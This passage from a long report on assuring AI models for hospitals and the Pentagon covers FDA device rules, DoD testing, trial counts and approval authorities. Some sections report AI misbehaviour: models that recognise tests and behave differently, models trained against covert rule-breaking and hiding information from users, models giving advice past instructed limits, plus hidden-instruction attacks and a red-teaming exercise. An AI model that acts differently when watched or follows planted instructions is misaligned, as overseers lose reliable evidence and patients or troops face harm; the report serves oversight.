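Other products are close to that line. In September the FDA cleared Chest XRay, software derived from a foundation model (a large model that developers adapt for many tasks). It detects stated abnormalities such as lung nodules and collapsed lungs (Hall, 2026, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*). Several tools that draft radiology reports have "breakthrough" status, most recently Harrison.ai's (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). That status brings closer contact with reviewers and priority in the queue, but it doesn't permit a sale.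 A separate pilot called TEMPO may let some companies collect real-world data without prior authorisation, including Limbic, whose AI voice agent provides cognitive behavioral therapy by phone.

### Can anyone assure a model without a use?

Both systems begin with a purpose, which suggests an argument against assuring frontier models at all:

1. Evidence that a system is safe is always evidence about some use, with particular users and conditions.
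2. A general-purpose model has no single use.
3. So nobody can assure the model as such.

The FDA's examples of decision support software are good evidence for the opening premise. Software that uses a patient's weight, smoking history and blood tests to predict future heart trouble can avoid enforcement. If it uses the same information to predict trouble within the next 24 hours, it is a device the FDA intends to oversee. The agency also treats software that recommends care for chronic back pain more leniently than software that recommends care after an accident. The calculation may be nearly identical, but in the urgent cases an error does more harm and the clinician has less time to catch it.

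But the conclusion doesn't follow from the argument as stated. A power drill has several uses, and its manufacturer can test each one. The argument works only if there are also too many uses to test and success in one shows too little about the others.

The claim about numbers is easy to defend. The FDA accepted in its discussion paper that a generative device may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test. The claim about what one success reveals is weaker, because a model that reasons well about one kind of document usually reasons well about others. Still, a buyer of a triage tool cares most about rare and dangerous mistakes, and a high average score on other tasks puts no useful limit on how often those happen.

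Doctors are an awkward case for the argument, because a medical license covers far more situations than any examiner could test. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes the "competency-based" approach in the FDA's discussion paper, which draws on comparing generative devices to doctors. A device might face something like the exams, supervision and public reporting that doctors face. The agency is looking at benchmarks for the exams.

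The comparison has limits. Exams work for doctors partly because doctors also spend years in supervised practice, and because examiners have a fair idea of the mistakes that people who pass tend to make. A model can answer hard questions correctly and then make a mistake that no nurse would. Hospitals also grant each doctor privileges for particular kinds of work, so a dermatologist can't perform heart surgery on the basis of a medical license alone.

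#### Letting the buyer define the use

The buyer could supply the missing purpose. The hospital could decide that its model will summarize notes before appointments and test only that. Device makers do this when they build on a general model, and UpDoc shows how much testing a narrow purpose can save. The FDA's summary of the evidence for UpDoc lists software documentation and usability studies with patients and clinicians, but no clinical study. The company could rely on the older insulin product and on a dosing calculation that engineers can check exactly.

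This reply succeeds, but it changes what the buyer is assuring. The evidence covers a product, meaning a particular model version with its instructions, screens, users and task, and doesn't support conclusions about the model outside that product.

The buyer also knows the use much better than it knows the model. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that even device makers may have limited access to information about a model they build on. The FDA has suggested a confidential "master file" that model developers could voluntarily submit to its reviewers. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

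*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want companies to bear more of the burden, arguing that the makers of generative AI devices are best equipped to evaluate them. That is probably right for a finished device sold for a stated purpose, but a developer can't test for conditions it doesn't know about, such as those in a particular hospital's waiting room.

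#### Properties that every use needs

A better objection to the argument is that some properties matter for every use. No buyer wants a model that leaks data or follows malicious instructions hidden in a document. Somebody could test each version of a model for these flaws once, and thousands of buyers could reuse the results. It would be wasteful for every county hospital to repeat the same attacks.

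This shows that the argument's conclusion is too strong. Testers can support particular claims about a model that carry over from one use to the next, even though nobody can establish that it is safe for everything. Those claims then become part of each buyer's case.

The level of resistance a model needs still depends on its use. Suppose hidden instructions work on a model once in 1,000 attempts. A patient who writes "put me first" on an intake form gets one attempt, so the hospital might accept that rate. The same rate would alarm intelligence staff, because an enemy who can plant 1,000 false reports has about a 63 percent chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. If the enemy learns which wording worked, the next attempt is much more likely to succeed.

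#### The open text box

A practical weakness of defining the use is that a user can go outside it with a single sentence. A doctor reading a summary can type "so what should I give him?" and the model will usually answer. The doctor may not notice that the task has changed from summarizing to recommending treatment.

In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (2024, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025), Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tried to induce two popular language models to give the kind of advice that would make software a medical device. The models readily did so across a range of scenarios, even when instructed to stay within the FDA's guidelines.

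Developers have replaced their models several times since then, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. The experiment also measured whether the models crossed a legal boundary, not whether their advice was bad. In an emergency, a correct answer that breaks the rule could save a life. Crossing the boundary is still a problem for assurance, because tests of the permitted use don't measure the quality of advice outside it.

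The hospital could run a small version of the experiment itself by setting the model up for summaries, asking it fifty ordinary follow-up questions about diagnosis and urgency, and counting how often it answers. If it answers often, a stricter instruction is probably not enough, and the hospital should change the product. It could remove the text box, so that the doctor picks a patient from a list and receives a page in a fixed format. UpDoc appears to work similarly, since patients can say what they like but the dose calculation accepts only certain facts.

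That makes the software less useful, and some staff will open another chat window if the official tool refuses. The hospital has to weigh these drawbacks against the risk, and the open box may be tolerable for a page of notes before a routine appointment.

### A stated use for each of the three jobs

For the summaries, the hospital could define the use as a one-page account of existing written notes, for a doctor who has the full record open before a scheduled appointment. This definition excludes scans, heart tracings and treatment advice. The hospital can test the tool on old records, checking especially whether its summaries omit allergies or medicines. If the emergency department later wants the same summaries, the hospital needs a new test, because doctors there may have no time to open the record.

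Triage needs much more. If a supplier sold the ranking tool for emergency departments, the FDA would probably treat it as a device and expect evidence for that purpose. The hospital's staff use a general chat account for the same purpose, so patients face the same danger without that review. The director should stop the practice until the hospital has either bought a product authorised for triage or built its own case for a stated group of patients. If it builds its own case, it should also ask the FDA whether a tool built in-house counts as a device.

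The FDA does not regulate the intelligence ranking, so the commander's staff would have to write the requirement, including how many reports the officers read and what an enemy might do to mislead the model. The model's success with penicillin allergies would be almost no evidence that it can rank intelligence reports. The staff could still reuse the hospital's checks that the model version stays the same, and perhaps some of its security tests.

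## Testing under realistic conditions

A written requirement for the intelligence ranking gives testers a target, but the officers also need to know whether the model meets it when they are tired and an enemy is sending false reports. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the rules for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems under such conditions. As issued in December 2024, it excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until test procedures for them mature.

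Pentagon testers therefore do not have to follow the manual when testing a frontier model. But the manual sets out what the department expects of simpler AI, such as software that spots vehicles in photographs, and a buyer can copy much of it.

### An operational test, step by step

Test planners start with the risks to the mission, which help determine how much testing the system gets. Their plan names the performance measures, explains how they will test people and machine together, and lists the results they must recheck after fielding. It also includes model cards and data cards, short documents on what each model can do, where it is weak and where its data came from.

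Next the testers need data. Developers build a model with training data and tune it with validation data. They share a third set, the test data, with the testers so that both sides measure the model consistently. The testers also keep an independent set that shares no items with the others and that the developers never see. This set must resemble real operations and include unfamiliar conditions and faulty inputs, and it should grow over time. To test the ranking, testers might write new reports based on an existing war plan, garble a few, and add some in a format the headquarters has never received.

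Keeping test data independent is harder with a frontier model. The buyer can't check its test cases against training data it has never seen, so it has to write new ones. If the model runs on the developer's computers, every test case passes through them, and the test set stays secret only if the developer agrees not to keep it or train on it. The manual assumes contracts that give the buyer much deeper access, covering the developer's training data, trained parameters and computing environment.

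The testers may examine the model on its own, but they must test it inside the complete system. They check how it interacts with other components, what happens when it makes an error, and whether compressing it to fit smaller computers has changed its behavior.

Testers measure how often the system does its assigned task correctly, how often it does something nobody intended, and how quickly it responds. They must also test whether users can predict what the system will do, notice when it misbehaves, and react in time. For a system that ranks reports, they could seat officers at their usual desks late in a night shift, give them 500 reports with an ambush warning ranked near the bottom, and count how many officers find it.

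Then somebody has to attack the system. The manual lists data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from), evasion (inputs designed to fool the model), and attempts to extract information from it. Finally, the testers have to evaluate their own test by measuring how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely the test data match field conditions.

Test plans must also account for hallucinations, meaning output that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source. This requirement is odd because the manual excludes generative AI, the kind of AI best known for hallucinations. Two days after the manual took effect, the Pentagon's AI office announced a separate toolkit for generative AI (CDAO, *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo*, 2024). The toolkit supports the department's guidance on the risks of generative AI, but it doesn't extend the manual's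 test procedures to those systems.

### What the developmental guidebook adds

Two months later, the Department of Defense published separate guidance for developmental testers, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). It describes the testing of generative AI as "still in its infancy" and leaves most of the topic for future editions. Its advice on machine learning in general is more useful, starting with the difference between average and worst-case performance.

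Aircraft testers can fly at a few chosen speeds and altitudes and estimate performance in between, because it mostly changes smoothly. A machine learning model, however, may give a very different answer after a tiny change in its input. The guidebook therefore recommends measuring average performance with a planned sample and looking for the worst cases with a separate search, in which each result guides the next attempt. For example, a tester who finds that a misspelled place name pushes a report down the ranking would then try other misspellings.

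Testers should also ask whether the data are suitable for training the model and for this mission, and which other missions they would be valid for. Testers may find "giraffing", in which a model detects giraffes where there are none because its training pictures contained too many of them.

A poorly chosen metric can make a useless system look good. If 2 of 500 reports warn of an attack, a model that marks no reports urgent is 99.6 percent accurate, but its recall, the share of real warnings it finds, is zero. Precision is the share of reports marked urgent that are urgent. The popular F1 score combines precision and recall with equal weight, but a commander might accept ten false alarms to avoid missing one ambush. According to the guidebook, testers should check that the metric reflects what users care about.

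The Pentagon's AI office has 13 concepts for testing human-machine teams, grouped by whether they help someone understand a situation, decide or act. For example, testers should find out whether users know the system's limits and rely on it about as much as its performance justifies. They should also assess the quality of training by trying it on typical troops, "not engineers, contractors, or 'golden' crews". The office found no ready-made measurements for two of the concepts: the system's explanations of itself and unexpected behavior that emerges in use.

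In some military systems, the government can't query the model separately from the product around it. The guidebook advises testing the whole product for typical machine learning failures, such as sensitivity to small changes and poor worst-case behavior. A hospital has the same problem when its records supplier has put a model behind a button.

### The FDA's evidence for an AI device

Device reviewers look for much of the same evidence. The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends test data independent of the development data, results with confidence intervals, and separate results for relevant patient groups. A device with good average results can still work badly on women or fail on one manufacturer's scanner.

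The usual measures are sensitivity (also called recall), which is the share of sick patients whom the device flags, and specificity, which is the share of healthy patients whom it does not flag. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) reported both for IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs, in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. They enrolled 900 patients at 10 primary care sites and set their targets in advance. Sensitivity was 87.2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 81.8 to 91.2, and specificity was 90.7 percent.

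The device met the sensitivity target of 85 percent, although the interval extends below it. The interval is wide because only about 200 of the patients had the disease. A buyer should look at the lower end of such an interval as well as the headline figure.

A tool with high sensitivity and specificity can still give mostly false alarms where the disease is rare. If a triage tool had 87 percent sensitivity and 91 percent specificity for sepsis, and 1 percent of 10,000 patients had it, the tool would flag 87 of the 100 septic patients and 891 patients without it, so only about one alarm in eleven would be right.

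When doctors will use a product's output, manufacturers often run a reader study, in which clinicians judge the same cases with and without the software. For OsteoDetect, which helps find wrist fractures on X-rays, 24 clinicians reviewed 200 cases. Reader studies resemble the Pentagon's tests of human-machine teams, but the clinicians usually work through a prepared set of cases without patients waiting.

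Many authorised devices have less evidence than this. In *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated*, Chouffani El Fassi, Abdullah and colleagues (2024) found no published clinical validation data for 226 of 521 authorised AI devices. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) examined the public summaries of 903 devices. The summaries reported clinical performance studies for 505 devices (56 percent) and stated that none had been done for another 218. Only 41 of the studies were prospective, meaning that researchers planned them before collecting the data, and 12 were randomised. Fewer than a third of the studies gave results by sex.

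The FDA may have seen evidence that isn't in the public summaries, and it has authorised hundreds of devices since these counts were made. Some products, such as software that sharpens a scan or a fixed insulin calculation like UpDoc's, don't need a clinical study because engineers can check them in other ways. Still, a hospital can't assume that an authorised device has been through a trial with patients like its own.

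### How many trials are enough?

Neither system sets one number of trials for every product, but the arithmetic gives a minimum. Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of cases. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small.

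The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very nearly −3. The hospital's triage test therefore needed about 300 cases without a miss to show a miss rate below 1 percent.

A test that allows no failures is also hard on good models. A model that fails once in 1,000 cases is ten times better than the 1 percent target, yet it has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 300 trials. Testers can allow a failure or two if they run more trials:

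| Failures allowed | Trials needed to show a rate below 1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |

The testers must choose the row before they start. If they begin with 299 trials, see a failure and then extend the test until it passes, they no longer have 95 percent confidence.

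If the hospital finds 40 uses for its model, from discharge letters to staff rosters, testing each one separately takes about 12,000 trials in total, all without a failure. If a clinician needs five minutes to judge each output, that is 1,000 hours of work. Each of the 40 claims could also be wrong, so if the hospital wants 95 percent confidence that all of them are true, a standard correction raises the requirement to about 665 trials per use, or nearly 27,000 in all.

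#### What the calculation assumes

The trials have to be independent. Suppose the hospital tests summaries on 300 notes, 30 from each of ten doctors, and one doctor's unusual abbreviations tend to confuse the model. If the correlation between outcomes for the same doctor is 0.1, the 300 notes provide only as much information as about 77 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1 percent to nearly 4. Running the same note 300 times would show how much the model's answers vary, but little about other notes.

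The test cases must be a fair sample of real use, and the system must stay the same throughout. A change to the standing instructions could change the failure rate even if the model's name stays the same.

Finally, reviewers have to recognise failures, which is harder when judging a summary than when checking whether a vehicle is in a photograph, because a summary has no single correct wording. DefenseScoop (2024) described this problem when Scale AI began developing tests of language models for the Pentagon. A model might give five generally accurate answers whose meanings could still differ because of their sentence structure. If the hospital's reviewers miss one bad summary in five, 300 trials with no reported failures support an upper bound on the failure rate of 1.25 percent, not 1 percent.

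#### Sharing evidence between uses

The total of 12,000 is based on the assumption that success in one use is no evidence of success in the next, which is too pessimistic. Summaries for the skin clinic and the heart clinic involve the same instructions, similar notes and similar mistakes. If the hospital has good reason to think the two uses have the same failure rate, it can pool the trials.

But pooling can hide one bad use among many good ones. If the hospital spread 300 clean trials evenly across all 40 uses, it could claim an average failure rate below 1 percent. With only seven or eight trials per use, though, any one of them could still fail about a third of the time. The hospital should pool uses only when they share the same task, kind of input and kind of harm, so results for discharge letters shouldn't count toward triage. It should test the most dangerous uses separately.

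Results from the old trials may not apply to a new version of the model, because those trials measured a different system. The hospital can save its test cases and rerun them in minutes, but people still have to judge the new answers. Another model could do a first round of grading if the hospital has measured how often that model misses a failure. Retesting also matters to the Pentagon, which wants new models in use within 30 days of their public release.

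### Red-teaming language models for military medicine

The Pentagon has tried red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. This finds failures faster than random sampling. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran a red-teaming exercise for the Pentagon's AI office, and the results came out in January 2025, according to Nextgov's *DOD announces completion of pilot to identify medical AI vulnerabilities* (2025). More than 200 clinicians and health analysts compared three language models on two possible uses, summarizing clinical notes and giving medical advice through a chatbot, according to Fox, in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*. They reported over 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases.

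This is close to the hospital's own plan for its summaries, and the design had two strengths. The participants knew military medicine, so they could notice a dangerous omission that a software engineer would miss. They also tested particular uses instead of the models in general.

But the 800 findings can't be converted into a failure rate without the number of attempts. If participants made 4,000 attempts, about one in five produced a finding, and if they made 80,000, one in a hundred did. People trying to cause failures will also find more of them than ordinary users would. The findings were also only "potential" problems, so some may have been harmless or duplicates.

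The exercise also can't show which of today's models is safe for summaries, because developers have since replaced their models. The prompts that caused trouble may stay useful longer than the results. If the Pentagon keeps them, it can try them on each new model, provided that it withholds some from developers. The hospital could collect its own prompts in an afternoon with a dozen nurses, then use a random sample of real notes to estimate how often the problems occur.

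### Where the method breaks for frontier models

Random sampling works best when testers know what they are sampling from. A year of appointments is a reasonable population for the summary tool, but nobody can list everything that staff might type into an open chat box. Even if the hospital sampled last month's conversations, staff would find new uses next month, and the measured failure rate would apply to an outdated mix of tasks. Removing the text box helps here too, because testers can then describe the population.

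#### Good scores, poor results

Public benchmarks are inexpensive because someone else has already written the questions and answers, but they often leave out the user. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) tested what difference users make by giving 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asking them what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some participants had help from one of three language models, while a control group used whatever sources they normally would.

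On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent, no better than the control group. Some participants left out important details, and others didn't act on a correct suggestion. Neither benchmarks of medical knowledge nor tests in which another model played the patient predicted these failures.

The models in that study are now old, and nurses would probably do better than members of the public. Even so, the result supports the Pentagon's insistence on testing systems with typical users. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that the department develop measures for human-AI teams and keep running benchmarks after buying a system.

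Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, drew a stronger conclusion from public evaluation results. In the institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, she argued that four commercial models in new Pentagon projects would probably miss the thresholds that defense systems normally have to meet in critical settings. She may be right, but if public tests are a poor guide to mission performance, they can't show whether the models would meet those thresholds, and the Pentagon would have to test them under mission conditions to find out.

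#### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) studied whether models can recognize tests, but not whether doing so changes their behavior. They asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. A model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing scores 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

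Recognising a test matters if it changes how a model behaves, and *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports signs that it sometimes does. The researchers trained two OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user. In one of the models, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. However, both models also became more likely to reason that they were being tested, and the researchers found evidence that this reasoning itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use.

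The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, found that models were distinguishing tests from real deployment more often than before.

The 3/*n* rule assumes that test cases are a fair sample of real use, which is false if the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them. More trials of the same kind won't help. If a model behaves well in every test it recognises, 12,000 clean trials could be as misleading as 300.

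The risk that a model will behave differently in a test than in ordinary use depends on the task. A model has little obvious reason to summarize a penicillin allergy more carefully when it is being tested. The risk is greater when testers check whether a model will obey a limit, admit a mistake or misuse its access to other systems, because the model passes such a test by behaving well.

A silent trial can make the hospital's tests harder to distinguish from real use. The hospital would send current patients' records to the model through the ordinary software, hide the ranking from the nurses, and later compare the ranking with what happened to the patients. The inputs would be the same as in real use, so they would contain few clues that the model was being tested. Old records with the names removed and dates from three years ago are easier to identify as a test. But a silent trial can't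 show how nurses react to the ranking, so the hospital would still need a simulation with staff.

### Who is left to test

All of this takes people, and the Pentagon's operational test office has had far fewer of them since the cuts of May 2025. *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that Hegseth's memo ordering the cuts cited an internal review, which had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of the best systems to troops. He expected to save $300 million a year. The salaries for the 96 abolished civilian positions would come to far less than that, so most of the savings presumably had to come from contracts.

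The office had filled only 106 of its 126 authorised civilian positions, so it lost fewer staff than posts. GAO also found that the changes streamlined some processes. But according to Military Times, the memo ended contractor support within seven days. GAO found that a stoppage on one support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months.

The recovery has been uneven. According to GAO, the program that assesses cyber defenses fell from 10 positions to 5 and was back to 9 by January 2026, while the land warfare group fell from 19 to 4 and had recovered only to 5. The office also lost most of its senior civilians. A critical letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) cites GAO's finding that these officials had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapon programs. Junior analysts may find it harder to tell those leaders that a test was too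 easy.

The cuts leave fewer people to question a weak plan or object when a program asks to skip a test, though testing continues because the services' own testers run most operational tests. The cuts also affect frontier models, because the same office wrote the AI manual and has to produce the missing procedures for generative AI with less than half its former authorised positions.

The Pentagon's AI office has similar problems. GAO reported in October 2026 that the department had counted 378 uses of AI by February, and officials thought the true number was probably higher. The office's council on responsible AI, where parts of the department compare methods, didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible AI plan were still unfinished, Oliverio reported. The Marine Corps told GAO that the department's responsible AI tools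 weren't available on classified systems, according to Bot Mutiny. The department accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage, but officials said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation.

GAO also surveyed ten military services, agencies and commands in summer 2025 about one AI use each. Four said no requirements for their system matched the department's responsible AI principles, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Four also said they had not identified the operational risks. Ten cases are too few to describe the whole department, and some of the systems may have been at an early stage.

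At 300 trials each, the 378 known uses would need about 113,000 trials, and the 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil would need 30 million. Most don't need that much testing, because an agent that formats travel claims, for example, can fail occasionally without hurting anyone. Testers could concentrate on the few that might get someone killed, but only if somebody has identified the risks.

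## Who has the authority to approve use

Before a system goes into use, someone has to review the test results and accept the remaining risk. At the Pentagon this can take three separate decisions: an official allows software to run on a network, the department allows the forces to field a weapon, and a commander chooses to use a tool in a mission. People often treat permission to run on a network as if it also covered fielding and mission use.

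| Decision | Who makes it at the Pentagon | What the evidence covers | Nearest hospital equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run software on a network | An authorizing official | Attackers, leaks and outages | The information security office |
| Field a weapon | The service that bought it, plus senior officials for some autonomous weapons | Whether the weapon is lawful and works as intended | The FDA for the device, then the hospital's own committee |
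| Use a tool in a mission | The commander | This mission, these people and this enemy | The clinician treating the patient |

A model that ranks intelligence reports needs permission to run on a network and a commander who wants to use it, but the rules for fielding weapons may never apply to it because it isn't a weapon.

### Permission to run on a network

The Pentagon's process for granting this permission, the authorization to operate (ATO), follows a framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. In outline:

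1. The system's owner describes what the system contains and connects to, and rates the harm if outsiders read its data, altered it or cut off access to it.
2. The owner picks security controls to match that rating from a NIST catalogue, such as encryption and smart-card logins.
3. Engineers install the controls and document them.
4. An assessor checks that the controls work. Any remaining weaknesses go into a plan with a deadline for each repair.
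5. The authorizing official reads the file and accepts the risk, accepts it with conditions, or refuses.
6. The owner monitors the system, and the official reconsiders after a major change or when the authorization expires, traditionally within three years.

Much of this evidence can be reused for products in a commercial cloud. The Impact Level 5 clearance behind GenAI.mil, for example, means that new customers don't each have to inspect the same data centers.

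The process often takes months, so it works poorly for software that changes every week. Since 2022 the Pentagon has offered continuous authorization to teams that constantly monitor their controls, actively defend against attacks and build software through an approved, secure process. These teams can release updates without a new signature for each one, because the official has authorized their way of working. In September 2025 the department announced a successor to the whole process, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which has five phases, from design to daily operations, and relies more on automated checks and live monitoring than on periodic paperwork.

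The Army has gone further with Project Gatekeeper, which opened on 23 October 2026. *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (Mitchell, 2026) describes how vendors can submit code to an isolated Army environment before the Army asks for bids and learn almost immediately whether it meets the security standards. Vendors currently need a Pentagon identity card, but the Army plans to open the service to anyone with a Login.gov account. It also plans to add frontier models to combine the security reports and help prioritize which flaws to fix. David Wright, the chief architect at the Army's software center, said the idea is to make the process more accessible, not to lessen the requirements.

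None of these versions checks whether a model's answers are right. Security specialists use "integrity" to mean only that nobody has altered the data without permission. A model could rank the only ambush warning last, on an encrypted server with perfect access logs, and every control would still work. Gatekeeper has a further limit because it tests code. A vendor whose product calls a frontier model over the internet would submit the connecting software but not the model, which stays with its developer.

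Security and answer quality sometimes overlap. If an enemy can change the ranking by planting instructions in a report, that is both a security flaw and a wrong answer, and a good security assessor might find it. But the same assessor has no reason to check whether the model understands artillery jargon.

### Permission to field a weapon

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems"* (2023), sets the policy for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

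Designers must make both kinds so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recounts that US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the situation. That reasoning has some merit, since a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles has seconds to act over empty sea, while a drone above a town may have an hour to act and could kill the wrong person in many more ways. But a tester can't measure "appropriate", and two commanders could disagree about it in good faith.

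Other parts of the directive are easier to test. A weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It must finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or prompt an operator for more input. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, see its status and switch its functions off.

Most autonomous weapons also need senior review at two points. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, and the vice chairman must approve it again. If a later change to the algorithms, mission or targets takes the weapon outside its approval, the process starts again. Semi-autonomous weapons are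 exempt from senior review, as are some defensive systems under human supervision, such as that ship's gun.

When there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review but not the legal review. A provision summarised by AGORA requires the secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any waiver under the directive, giving the reason, the system involved and the expected duration. The notice can include a classified annex, so the public may never learn of a waiver.

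The directive therefore permits autonomous weapons under certain conditions. Its 2023 text does not require a human operator in the loop, although a defense official told NOTUS in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive one "has always been in the loop". Just Security found no reports that the United States has fielded an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but also no direct Pentagon statement that it hasn't.

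### Tools that only recommend targets

The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", which can include language models used in targeting. Suppose a model processes thousands of reports and proposes a building as a target. An officer approves it, someone enters the coordinates, and a missile flies there. The directive may cover the missile, but the missile needs no senior review because it only follows its operators' instructions. The most doubtful judgment in the sequence was the model's choice of target, which the directive doesn't cover because the model isn't a weapon.

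Limiting this review to weapons is practical, because maps, spreadsheets and phone calls also influence strikes, and three of the Pentagon's most senior officials can't review each one. But a ranked list of targets affects what gets struck much more than a map does. If the officers have time to examine only the top 50 proposals, the model's ranking has already ruled out the rest.

Some rules still apply to such tools. Whoever orders the strike must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive repeats, also call for "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within those uses. A general-purpose chatbot given to a staff officer has no defined use to test. Just Security argues that the war in Iran has shown AI entering the targeting process before anyone aims a weapon, and calls on the Pentagon to clarify where AI advice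 belongs.

### The overdue revision

NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon until 3 September 2026, 90 days from 5 June, to update the directive. As of early December, no revised version appears to be public. Nearly two weeks after the deadline, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) still described the 2023 directive as the current rule. A new text may exist in draft or classified form.

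Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the pace a week after the president signed the memorandum. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that an update that cut reviews or compressed testing could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded system into causing such an incident on an ally's territory, in the hope that the ally would close its bases or airspace to US forces. His first question addressed the gap in the directive by covering targeting recommendations from decision-support software as well as weapons. NOTUS reported the following week that he had received no reply.

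Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version of the directive, told NOTUS he was less worried about the update because he trusts the military to want weapons that work. He would still like Congress to write the human role in decisions about force into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee had already approved text to that effect in its draft of the 2027 defense authorization act. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would turn the directive's review process into law and explain human judgment in more detail. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses, and could not let AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

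The same draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the committee was not trying to slow it down. NOTUS noted that the text would also forbid planning attacks with AI unless people exercise appropriate judgment. That could cover recommendation tools, but it again relies on the undefined word "appropriate". The draft relies on the Pentagon's operational test office, which lost most of its authorised civilian posts in 2025, to confirm that systems work in realistic conditions. Congress had not finished the bill by early December.

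### Who may set requirements aside

Putting the review into law would also protect it from waivers. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive "non-statutory" testing, contracting and hiring requirements, meaning those that Congress did not write into law. The board could not waive the section 1533 assessments, because they are statutory. The department's AI test manual is only policy, so the board seems able to waive it. It is less clear whether the board could set aside Directive 3000.09, which has its own waiver procedure.

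*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) says many of the barriers were long overdue for removal. An agent that formats travel claims doesn't need as much paperwork as a missile, and a program manager who has to persuade six offices of this may give up. A single board can settle the matter in one meeting and compare requests from across the department.

But they also argue that the Pentagon has removed requirements faster than it has built the means to evaluate what it buys. On 1 May it raised the number of frontier AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without matching increases in evaluation facilities, staff or legal support. NSPM-11 made assurance a priority but assigned no office or money to it. The department also missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its main AI projects.

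Their evidence on the models themselves is weaker. They cite a 2025 benchmark on which models invented answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions, but developers have since replaced those models. The stronger argument, which doesn't depend on any particular error rate, is that a waiver removes the duty to look for a fault without removing the fault. That is a reasonable trade-off for a travel-claims agent, but for a tool that proposes targets, the board ought to say which other evidence it accepted in place of the missing test and who will answer for the result.

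### The clinician and the hospital committee

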